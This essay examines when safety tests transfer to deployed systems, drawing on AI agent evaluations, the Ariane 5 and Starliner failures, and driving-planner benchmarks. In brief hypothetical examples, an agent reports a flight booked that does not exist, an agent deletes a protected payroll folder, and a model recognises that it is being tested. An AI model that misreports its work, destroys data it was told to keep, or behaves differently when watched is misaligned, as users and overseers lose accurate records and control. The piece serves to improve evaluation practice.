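# When a safety test must share the architecture of the deployed system

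## What a safety test contains and what it is meant to show

A safety test runs a system under chosen conditions to learn whether it will cause harm when people use it. Engineers run such tests on spacecraft, self-driving cars and AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. The test setup usually differs from the system that goes into service. For example, engineers may test driving software on computer-rendered street scenes, or give an AI agent dummy files instead of a company's real ones. Yet people use the result to judge the *deployed system*, meaning the complete system in use, with its hardware or serving software, its tools and its safeguards. A test result *transfers* if it also holds for the deployed system.

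The *evaluation harness* is everything the testers put around the system under test: the simulated world, the interfaces, the clock, the recording and the scoring. A *stand-in* is a model, emulator or mock that replaces a real component during the test. Whether a stand-in is harmless or makes the result worthless depends on what the test is supposed to prove, so testers can rarely tell by inspecting the stand-in alone.

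### The loop

In both cars and AI agents, an *observation pipeline* turns the state of the world into input, a decision-maker picks an action, and the action changes the world, which then supplies the next input.

In an automated car, cameras and lidar (laser range-finding) scan the street. Perception software identifies lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and localization software estimates where the car is. A planner chooses a path, and a controller converts it into steering, braking and acceleration. The car moves, and the sensors then record the street from a slightly different place. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, describes this modular design alongside "end-to-end" systems, in which a learned model replaces some or all of these stages. Both designs run in this loop, so an error in one decision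 affects the next. If the car drifts ten centimetres to the left, it has to make its next decision from that position.

An AI agent might be asked to repair a login page that accepts an empty password. The agent's world is a machine with the site's code on it. The language model receives only text. Software called the *scaffold* turns the model into an agent by managing its prompts, tools and memory and controlling when it stops. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the scaffold calls a tool and puts the file's contents into the next prompt. When the model then outputs an edit, the scaffold applies it, runs the site's tests and returns the failures as text. The *serving stack* is the hardware and software that run the model's weights and return its output. *Safeguards* block or limit harmful actions. For example, a classifier may stop a dangerous request, or a permission check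 may hold a command until a person approves it.

The coding job comes from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers that calls the scaffold an "agent harness." The guide points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. It also distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. An agent can end by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. To catch this, the evaluation harness needs a database that the agent's actions can change.

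### Open loops, closed loops and the ladder of tests

In an *open-loop test*, testers score the system's outputs, but the outputs do not change what the system sees next. For example, engineers can play a recorded drive to the driving software and compare its steering with the human driver's. The recording cannot show the software drifting into the next lane, because every frame comes from where the human drove. In a *closed-loop test*, the outputs do change the next input. Open-loop tests are easy to repeat, and they may be enough for a narrow question, such as whether a detector finds the pedestrian in a picture. They are riskier for whole systems. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to studies in which offline and online tests disagreed about which inputs cause failures. A written exam for a language model is an open-loop test, while a task with tools is a closed-loop test, in which a mistake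 at one step can spoil later steps.

Engineers rank closed-loop tests by how much of the real system they contain. In a *model-in-the-loop* test, the lowest level, even the driving logic is a computational model. A *software-in-the-loop* test runs the real software against a fully simulated body and world. A *hardware-in-the-loop* test runs real hardware, such as the car's control computer, against a world simulated in real time. A *vehicle-in-the-loop* test puts a physical car into a partly or fully virtual environment. The highest level is the real system in the real world. Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested one small car at several of these levels. Tests of an AI agent can be ranked in a similar way, from scripted imitations of a tool's replies, through real tools on an isolated machine, to the finished product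 working on a customer's files.

The name of a rung does not fully specify which parts of a test are real and which are simulated. A physical control computer can process simulated camera images, and a real car can brake for a virtual pedestrian. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore classify six parts of each driving test separately: the scenario (road and weather), the other road users, perception, localization, actuation, and the control computer with its software. They do not assume that a test with more physical parts provides stronger evidence. A scaled-down car, for example, has real sensors and motors, but its results may not hold for a full-size car.

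### Three claims

How much a test has to establish depends on the claim. One kind of claim is that a system *can* do something, such as break into a computer network. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (displaying it). A success is therefore good evidence of the capability, but a failure is only weak evidence that the system lacks it, since the agent may just have been missing a tool or run out of budget.

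OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on practice networks built for attack exercises. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible setup for a capability claim, and warns that refusals can hide the behaviour under test. A good capability test may therefore deliberately use a better scaffold and fewer safeguards than the product. Even so, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that the tests of its time were generally insufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

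Another kind of claim is about what a system tends to do when given the chance. Researchers call such a tendency a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Among systems of similar capability, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. Propensities also change with circumstances. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), testers use system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text, to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3. If a few lines of instruction can change a model's propensities, a different scaffold may too, and so may evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A claim about propensity therefore needs test input that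 resembles the input in real use, though how closely is unsettled. OpenAI leaves propensity out of its recommendations and calls for more work on how the choice of scaffold affects it.

The remaining claim is that the system fails less often than some rate, which is very different from a claim about what it can do. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its tries. In three tries, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and a 42% chance of succeeding every time. The 98% matters if the task is an attack and the attacker is willing to keep trying, while the 42% matters to customers who expect the agent to work every time.

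An evaluation harness also has to meet different requirements depending on whether the tester wants to find a failure or show that failures are rare. Suppose a firm wants an agent to clear old files off its servers, but fears that it will delete a folder marked for keeping. A tester builds a mock file server to look for one such deletion. She may set any conditions she likes, such as misleading folder names, muddled instructions and a nearly full disk. On the forty-first try, the agent deletes the payroll folder. Differences between the mock and the real server don't matter here as long as the events of that run could also happen on the real server. She can check this by replaying the run there on a copy of the data. If the real server would have required a confirmation that the mock left out, she may have found only a fault in her mock.

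Now the firm asks her to show that such deletions happen in fewer than one task in a thousand. If each task independently has probability *p* of causing a deletion, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001, this chance falls to 5% at *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995 tasks. She runs that many, sees no deletion and reports with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand.

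But the bound describes the agent on the mock server, with the mix of tasks she gave it. Suppose the real server times out during one task in 200, and after half of these timeouts the agent loses track and deletes the wrong folder. The mock never times out, so another 30,000 runs on it would only have made her more confident in the wrong number. In real use the agent will fail once in 400 tasks, two and a half times the rate she thought she had excluded. Her first job needed only one faithful path to a failure, but the second needed every path that adds noticeably to the total, each occurring about as often as it does in real use.

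### Why testers do not simply use the real system

Testing the deployed system in its real surroundings would remove the problem of the mock server, but it takes far too long when failures are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to cars. Human driving in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

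Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven nearly the smaller distance. By June 2026 it had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which it says is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. The miles are enough to measure less rare events, such as crashes with serious injury or worse. Waymo's cars had 0.01 of these per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. But these figures came after deployment, too late to inform the decision to deploy. They also pool many software and hardware releases, because splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics. Using them as evidence about the current system therefore requires an argument that the older miles apply to it.

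Road tests also expose other people to the failures that testers hope to find. Similarly, an agent with real access can delete real files during a test just as it can in service. Simulation avoids this, costs less, runs in parallel and can repeat a rare situation at will. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and substituted its own driving system for the people involved. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. No one could run that study on a road. The value of such a study depends on how well the simulated cars, sensors and drivers match the real ones. If the simulation is easier than reality, failures of the real system don't show up, which produces what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. If it is harder than reality, engineers get false alarms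 and spend their time on faults of the simulator.

### Five kinds of difference

A test setup can depart from the deployed system in its components, interfaces, observations, timing and safeguards.

| Kind of difference | What it concerns | In a car test | In a test of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Which parts are present, and which are stand-ins | A computed model replaces tyres and brakes | A mock file server replaces the real one |
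| Interfaces | How the parts pass commands and data to one another | Steering commands skip the car's own wiring | Testers reach the model by a different route from the product's |
| Observations | What reaches the decision-maker | Rendered images replace camera images | A few tidy invented files replace years of clutter |
| Timing | How long each step takes, including *latency*, the time between an observation and the action based on it | The simulator pauses while the software computes | The tools answer at once and never time out |
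| Safeguards | What blocks or limits a harmful action | Emergency braking is off | Classifiers and permission checks are off |

One change can fall under several of these at once. For example, the tester's mock server was a stand-in component, and its timing ruined her estimate. How easily a difference can be seen is a poor guide to how much it matters. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera recording with a similar simulation and identify four obvious differences, in the look of the image, the vehicle model, the road markings and the other road users. They add that a separate investigation is needed to find out whether any of these changes what the driving software does. Of their 235 studies, only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four families (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and even measurements from several families do not establish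 which difference altered a verdict.

A difference that nobody can see may matter more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS through a service that forwards requests to many hosting companies. The model has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. With one host, Amazon Bedrock, the setting was lost before it reached the model, so all three levels gave the same performance. The test used the right model and the right questions, but the interface between them was faulty.

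## Ariane 5 and Starliner: spacecraft tested with stand-ins for flight hardware

A spacecraft contains many computers from different suppliers, and engineers often test one of them while software imitates the others. Engineers ran long programmes of such tests for the European rocket Ariane 5 and Boeing's Starliner capsule, but both still had faults on their first flights, in 1996 and 2019. In both cases, engineers could later identify which missing or faulty part of the test had hidden the fault.

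### How Ariane 5 broke up

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, carrying four research satellites. Less than a minute after ignition, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed an inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to the conversion of one number into a shorter format.

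The number came from the inertial reference unit, a box of laser gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The unit calculated the rocket's orientation and velocity and sent them to the main on-board computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles to keep the rocket on course. A second, identical unit ran alongside as a backup. The units' design, especially the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

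Before launch, an alignment routine works out which way is down and where north lies. It assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the designers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that the launch team could stop the countdown in its last seconds and restart it without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Ariane teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept the routine so that the two rockets would have the same software. The routine therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight.

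The failure took less than three seconds. The times below count from the ignition command for the main engine, about seven seconds before lift-off.

1. The alignment routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so this value grew much larger than the designers had expected.
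2. At 36.7 seconds, the backup unit tried to convert the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
3. The specification required the unit to report any such error and then shut down its processor. The backup unit did so.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer could not switch to the backup, because the backup had already stopped.
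5. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic bit pattern. The main computer processed this as flight data and ordered a large correction for a deviation that had never occurred.
6. The nozzles swung to their limits and turned the rocket more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air. At about 39 seconds the aerodynamic load pulled the boosters off the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

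The project's engineers had found seven variables that could overflow in a conversion and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that these three either had a physical limit or lay far below the maximum. This was wrong for horizontal bias, one of the three, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data.

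### Why the engineers left the real unit out

Ariane 5's engineers tested the flight control system at several levels, from single pieces of equipment to the whole system. Each level was meant to check what the level below could not. At the lowest level, they exposed the inertial unit to harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5. But they never ran it through the countdown, timeline and trajectory of an Ariane 5 flight. The partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the tests followed the specification.

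Engineers could also have caught the fault at the simulation facility, where they ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight. They varied the rocket, the atmosphere and the simulated equipment failures. Many of the components were real, but specially written software modules replaced both inertial units. Engineers did connect a real unit for some open-loop tests, but these apparently checked only the electrical connections and basic communication.

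The original plan had been better. No test bench can reproduce the accelerations of a launch in all three axes, so a real unit in the loop needs some artificial signals. One method was to put the unit on a moving table, which would stimulate the gyroscopes, and to inject simulated accelerometer signals. A cheaper method was to inject both kinds of signal. Either would have run the unit's complete software and most of its electronics. The project chose the cheaper method, but in 1992 it decided to leave the real units out, for four reasons:

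- The equipment-level tests should already have qualified the unit.
- The electronics that created the artificial signals were not precise enough to test the navigation software.
- Engineers can simulate failures of the unit only with a model of it.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which made the connection more complicated and might reduce precision further.

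The board called these arguments "technically valid" but still thought the decision was risky, because a system test also has to verify the whole system for its particular use. It would have accepted less precise signals to include the unit in the test, since engineers could show that the guidance was precise through analysis and computer simulation.

The board's argument is more convincing. Signals must be precise to show that the rocket will reach the right orbit, but precision hardly matters when testing whether the unit will keep running, because a value far above its limit will overflow even if the signals are a little rough. The argument about simulated failures is sound for random breakdowns, where one unit fails and the other takes over. But a model can fail only in the ways its programmers gave it, and here a design error stopped both units almost at once. The claim that the unit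 was already qualified relied on tests that had never included the new trajectory. The board accepted simulators in system tests, but only after a careful check that earlier levels of testing had covered everything the simulator left out.

An inertial unit is also unusually hard to replace with a stand-in. Drawing on their experience as NASA flight directors for Starliner, Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues write in *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (2020) that a power controller's software is fairly easy to emulate, but an inertial unit's software may be nearly as complex as the flight computer's.

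The journalist Furniss reported a less charitable account of the decision. According to the project manager of the lost satellites, which were worth more than $500 million, management had refused to approve a system test when it chose the Ariane 4 equipment. The board's report does not mention a refusal, and the customer who had just lost the satellites was not a neutral source. In both accounts, the project team knew the test was missing and decided against it.

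### Real hardware on the old trajectory

Putting the real unit into the simulation would not have exposed the failure if the engineers had fed it an Ariane 4 flight. The same type of unit had been flying on Ariane 4 without this failure, because horizontal bias cannot reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of that rocket's trajectory.

| | Ariane 4 trajectory | Ariane 5 trajectory |
|---|---|---|
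| Simulated output of the unit | No overflow | No overflow (system tests before the flight) |
| The unit's real software | No overflow (Ariane 4 flights) | Overflow (flight 501, and simulations after it) |

Only the combination in the bottom right corner exposes the fault. After the flight, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer, in a simulated environment that included the trajectory data from flight 501, and reproduced the chain of events that shut the units down. The test needed no gyroscopes, turntable or rocket. They completed it within about five weeks, since the board began work on 13 June and dated its report 19 July.

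The test therefore needed the unit's real software, including an alignment routine that had no purpose in flight. It also needed Ariane 5's trajectory and real timeline, with the routine still running half a minute after lift-off. A programmer who writes a stand-in from a description of the unit's purpose has little reason to include a leftover routine. Stand-ins in general have this weakness, since they tend to reproduce only the functions people know about.

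Lions and the board wrote that an equipment-level test with simulated Ariane 5 signals "would" have exposed the failure, but only that the system simulations "could" have detected it if they had included the unit. The easiest remedy might have been to compare the unit's operating limits with the planned trajectory, which would have revealed the conflict without a test. The board wanted every supplier of critical equipment to declare such limits.

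The loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, which killed all seven astronauts, is a more painful example of real hardware tested under the wrong conditions. *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, a paper by Gill, Gurecki and other NASA engineers, recounts that engineers fired the solid rocket motor successfully seven times on the ground before the first shuttle flight. But they fired it lying on its side, and they never tested it in cold like that of 28 January 1986, when *Challenger* launched. That morning the two boosters measured 25 and 8 degrees Fahrenheit (−4 and −13 °C), while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53 degrees (12 °C).

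The board blamed the loss of Ariane 5 on errors in the specification and design of the inertial unit's software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, instead treated the loss as a failure of system engineering. The facts about testing fit this reading well. The conversion did no harm on the rocket it was written for, but it caused the loss when the project moved the unit to a faster rocket without checking the old assumptions.

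The board's recommendations addressed both the missing component and the missing input. The board asked the project to switch off the alignment routine at lift-off and to include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. It also asked for a test facility that had as much real equipment as technically feasible and used realistic input data, and for complete closed-loop simulations before every mission.

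ESA accepted the criticism. In *Ariane-5*, an ESA article of February 1997, De Dalmau and Gigou described the tests as "insufficiently representative" and reported a plan of more than 40 actions. Until then the project had treated each box and the software inside it as one item, so nobody had studied the software as closely as the box. The new rules made the software a separate item. They also made the company in charge of the rocket's overall design the "Software Architect", responsible for understanding how all the programs worked together. The extra work moved the planned date of the second launch from July to mid-September, according to ESA's *Ariane 502 launch campaign* (1997).

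On Ariane 5's second flight, the rocket rolled more than engineers had predicted, and the main stage shut down early. ESA (1998) reported that engineers then fired the engine three times on a stand with a device for measuring roll torque, the twisting force that the engine exerts on the rocket, and found values very similar to those in flight. Firing a real engine on the stand without this device would not have measured the torque.

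### Starliner's clock

Boeing built Starliner to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and NASA required a flight without a crew first. The capsule took off on 20 December 2019 on an Atlas V, a United Launch Alliance (ULA) rocket. It was due to reach the station about 25 hours later.

Starliner has a mission clock that should start from zero at lift-off. According to NASA, the capsule set this clock from the rocket's, which has the correct launch time only in the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown. Because of a coding error, Starliner read the time before this phase had begun, so its clock was about 11 hours ahead.

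The clock error would not have mattered for most of the flight. NASA said in its statement that "a few maneuvers" depended on the clock, but Dempsey and colleagues, who include flight directors on duty that day, write that the mission used it directly only for the engine burn that lifts the capsule into a stable orbit after it leaves the rocket. To simplify the trajectory calculations, the designers had scheduled this burn at a fixed clock reading, about half an hour after lift-off. When Starliner separated from the rocket, its software calculated that the time for the burn had already passed, and the engines did not fire.

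Controllers in Houston sent commands for a manual burn, but the satellite link kept dropping out and not all of the commands got through in time. The capsule therefore began the burn while still pointing its solar panels at the sun. This wasted propellant, and the station ended up just out of reach. Aerospace America later wrote that the coding error made the capsule fire its thrusters at the wrong time. The flight directors instead describe a skipped burn followed by an inefficient manual one.

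Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports that Boeing and ULA had tested the connection between capsule and rocket in joint simulations, which covered the launch and stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket. John Mulholland, who managed the Starliner programme, told reporters on 28 February 2020 that running the simulations "for a number of minutes longer" would have exposed the error.

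The Nation Thailand's *Boeing admits it failed to test the Starliner spacecraft adequately* (2020), a report of the same briefing, explains that the engineers mainly wanted the joint test to show whether the two vehicles were communicating correctly. They were, and the test ended before anyone discovered that the capsule was reading the wrong time through the interface.

A longer run would have revealed this because the burn would not have happened. Comparing the capsule's clock with the true mission time at separation would have revealed it more quickly. Dempsey and colleagues mention that Starliner's software had such cross-checks elsewhere but not here, and that Boeing would add them before the next flight.

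The extra minutes would have let the error take effect only if the simulation had also started early enough for Starliner to read the wrong time. If the engineers had started it in the terminal count, with the rocket's launch time already correct, Starliner would have read the correct time and fired its engines on schedule, however long the simulation ran.

### Starliner's thruster map

While Starliner was in orbit, Boeing's engineers searched the rest of its software for similar errors. They found one in the sequence for dropping the service module, which holds the main engines and propellant. Starliner drops this module shortly before re-entering the atmosphere, and the module must then fire its own thrusters to move clear of the crew capsule.

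A propulsion controller manages these firings using a "jet map", a table of the thrusters and valves. Starliner needs one map while the two modules are connected and another after they separate. Mulholland said at the briefing that Boeing had included only the first, according to Spaceflight Now. Boeing had based the controller on a design from another programme, so reuse contributed to the error, as it had on Ariane 5.

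A qualification test should have found this. But when Boeing ran the test, the real controller was in New Mexico, where another team needed it to test-fire the thrusters. The engineers used an emulator instead, and it did not have the correct map either. Its mistakes were apparently compatible with the software's, so the test passed. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the lab. Engineers repeated the sequence with it while Starliner was in orbit, found the error and sent up a correction before re-entry.

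The engineers tested the same sequence with the emulator and with the real controller, and only the real controller exposed the fault, which is unusually clear evidence against using a stand-in. The test with the real controller was also quick, since they ran it and fixed the software during a flight of about two days.

It is less certain how bad the consequences would have been. Boeing (2020) said the thrusters would have fired incorrectly but that the result was "unclear". Spaceflight Now reported that the service module could have hit the crew module and damaged its heat shield. The Japan Times' *NASA faults Boeing critical software defects failed Starliner test flight* (2020) reported NASA's view that either of two software errors could have destroyed the capsule.

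The account of the emulator's role comes from Mulholland. NASA did not mention it when describing the error, but its list of corrections included using emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues". This is hard to apply because engineers need to know what issues to expect before they can judge whether an emulator is similar enough to reveal them. Boeing's new rule, that any piece of avionics important to a qualification test must be in the lab before the test starts, was easier to check.

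A stand-in can also hide a fault by placing less demand on the software than the real hardware would. Gill and colleagues describe a ground test of the American laboratory module for the International Space Station. Engineers operated the complete module as astronauts would, with several activities in parallel and the main computers under maximum load. The computers crashed because their tasks took longer than the time available. The engineers traced the problem to their software development lab, which had simulated the traffic on the module's data connections inaccurately. They reworked and retested the software before launch.

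### Would a complete test have taken too long?

NASA's safety panel was surprised to learn that Boeing had never run the whole mission in one test. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* (Weitering, 2020) reports Mulholland's reply that Boeing had tested extensively in labs in Denver and Houston, but had divided the mission into "chunks" because a single run from launch to docking would take the computer more than 25 hours. He said the engineers had considered the shorter tests adequate, and denied that cost had been a reason.

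Shorter tests have advantages. In the 120 hours of a five-day simulation, engineers could run 240 half-hour tests, each with a different failure. A long run mostly simulates uneventful flight, and a fault near the end may force engineers to start again. So it was reasonable to divide the mission, but much less reasonable to run no test that crossed the boundaries between the parts.

Boeing could have caught both errors without simulating a full mission, so the mission's length does not explain why it missed them. The clock error would have shown up in a few more minutes of simulation, and the thruster error in one short sequence run with the right controller. The better argument for a complete run is that nobody knew beforehand which tests would reveal the errors. Mulholland admitted that the team had not recognised how sensitive the flight was to the clock. A run from countdown to landing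 uses the clock, the jet maps and everything else in the order of the real mission, so it can catch a bad handover that no one thought to test.

Engineers can get part of this benefit from short tests if each test starts in the exact state in which the previous one ended, so that a wrong clock carries over into the next segment. If they reset everything to its correct value before each segment, they erase the error they are looking for.

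Boeing later showed that a complete run was feasible. SciTechDaily's *Boeing's Starliner Completes Full Space Station Mission Simulation* (2021), a text supplied by NASA, describes a five-day rehearsal in the company's software lab in Houston. The run started 26 hours before the simulated launch, early enough to include the period when Starliner had read the wrong time, and continued through docking, the stay at the station, undocking and landing. Mission controllers used the real flight procedures, and astronauts followed the important events on crew displays. The preparations took several months, including weeks of practice runs. Despite this serious expense, Boeing kept its shorter tests and committed to a full rehearsal before every flight. NASA reported that Boeing ran another before the first flight with astronauts.

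A joint NASA and Boeing team recommended the rehearsal as one of 80 changes. AmericaSpace's *Atlas V, Starliner Set for Historic Space Station Launch on Friday* (2021) lists 21 changes to testing and simulation, including a search for gaps in simulators and emulators, and 35 concerning documents, reviews and the involvement of experts. ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020) reports that the complete test before each flight was to use as much flight hardware as possible.

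This wider list reflects the fair objection that the tests were not the only problem. Doug Loverro, then head of human spaceflight at NASA, called the two errors "likely only symptoms" of a deeper problem in how Boeing developed software. The Ariane board also saw reviews as the main protection against failures. A better test would have caught both Starliner errors, but it would not have shown why competent engineers had written them or how many others remained in a million lines of code.

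Some complete tests are impractical. Gill and colleagues give the example of the large bearings that turn the space station's solar panels. Designers meant the bearings to last 30 years, but the programme had neither the time nor the money to test them for that long, and engineers had no accepted way to speed up the test. In late 2007 the bearings became so hard to turn that operators had to stop them. Gill and colleagues also note that some spacecraft parts cannot be connected under Earth's gravity, and that parts of NASA's Artemis moon missions will meet for the first time in space.

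Even a very thorough lab needs some stand-ins. NASASpaceflight's *ASAP urges NASA to build cross-program computer test capability for Artemis* (2020) quotes a member of NASA's safety panel complaining that separate teams were validating parts of the first Artemis rocket with emulators, although the parts had to fly as one system. It notes that a joint lab with all the flight computers would still have to simulate the engines and other mechanical systems. A 25-hour computer run is a modest demand compared with a 30-year bearing test or a meeting in lunar orbit. The Ariane test was also a modest demand, and the project had already planned a workable form of it.

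Starliner's later flights show the limits of the new rehearsals. On the second uncrewed flight, in 2022, the capsule reached the station, but three thrusters on its service module failed, as Aerospace America reports. Thrusters failed again on the first flight with astronauts, in 2024. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures and gaps in qualification among the findings of NASA's investigation. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026), overheating in the housings around the thrusters was still an obstacle to the next flight in June 2026. The rehearsals took place in a software lab with simulated sensor data, so engineers could check the command to fire a thruster but not how hot its housing would get.

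## Driving software scored on recorded drives

Splitting Starliner's mission into short tests can hide an error if each test starts from correct values. An open-loop test of driving software also starts from correct values, and does so at every frame. Researchers give the planner the sensor data from a recording of a person driving, up to a certain moment, often with the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left". The planner outputs a path for the next few seconds, and the researchers measure how far it is from the path the person drove.

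A steady drift can therefore look harmless. If a planner always aims five centimetres too far to the left, its error on the recording is only five centimetres at every frame. On the road, forty such plans would put the car two metres to the left if nothing corrected the drift.

### Evidence from 2018 to 2023

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well a model's error on recorded drives predicts how well it drives. They trained 45 models to steer from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator, varying the training data, the network and the training method. They scored the models on recordings of an automated expert driving, then had them drive to a series of destinations in a town and weather absent from the training data. Among the half of the models with the lowest error, the correlation between steering error and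 the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39.

Two of the models had the same average squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one model completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip. The model that crashed had made a large steering mistake in a turn, but the mistake was too brief to change its average error much.

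The correlation rose to 0.54 when the researchers occasionally disturbed the expert's steering so that the recordings included recoveries. With images from three cameras, two of them turned 30 degrees to the sides, it reached 0.77. This suggests that much of the problem came from situations missing from ordinary recordings, since a good driver rarely gets into a position that needs correcting. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that the study used only two towns, both very simple, and models that controlled only the steering.

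nuScenes is a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore, that many researchers used to compare planners. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues at Baidu (2023) built a planner with no camera or lidar input that scored better than two planners with cameras. It received 21 numbers, which described the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. Its paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, while the errors of the camera-based planners, VAD-Base and UniAD, were 0.37 and 1.03 metres.

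The blind planner had a slightly higher collision rate than VAD-Base (0.19% against 0.14%), but the difference was two or three cases in 4,819. The collision check was also unreliable. It divided the street into half-metre squares, and at this resolution it counted about 2% of the human drives as collisions, although the drivers had hit nothing.

A planner can do well on nuScenes without seeing the road because most of the driving is straight ahead, so a car's recent motion is a good guide to its next few seconds. The command also revealed part of the answer, since the researchers derived it from where the human went next. But even without the command, the blind planner's error was only 0.35 metres. Zhai and colleagues called their planner an "impractical toy". *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that planners with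 cameras also relied mainly on the car's own motion when they had access to it. The distance score therefore could not distinguish a planner that responds to what is on the road from one that could never brake for a pedestrian.

A worse driver can even get a better open-loop score. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared planners on nuPlan, which contains 1,300 hours of real driving and a simulator in which a planner controls the car for 15 seconds. Other cars in the simulator either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car. The open-loop score, out of 100, measures how closely the planner's path matches the human's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards progress and comfort, and usually falls to zero for a scenario in which the planner causes a collision or leaves the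 road.

| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic | Closed-loop score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | A small neural network that receives the centre line of the route and the car's recent motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | A rule from 2000 for following a lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 variants of this rule and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
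| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with learned corrections to the path beyond the first two seconds | 84 | 93 | 92 |

In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver. This was harmless and kept the car on the road, but it resulted in a very poor open-loop score. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but after half a second of simulated driving it began to extrapolate its own errors, and it eventually left the road.

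PDM-Hybrid is the clearest case. Its learned corrections doubled the open-loop score but had no effect on how the car drove, because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned path. An early version of this planner won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged the open-loop score with the two closed-loop scores.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later nuPlan paper, reports the same pattern but warns that the reacting cars follow a rule much like IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. This cannot explain the whole gap, because IDM did just as well in replayed traffic. A more serious limitation is that the simulator gave every planner the exact positions of the road and the other vehicles, so the comparison covers planning but not perception errors.

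### How small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) had already given a mathematical reason to distrust open-loop scores. A planner that learns by imitation trains on situations the expert encountered, but in use its own actions determine which situations come next. Let ε be the planner's error rate per step on the expert's situations, and let each step of a drive carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the planner's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. By comparison, a constant error rate of ε would produce an average of *T*ε mistakes over the same drive.

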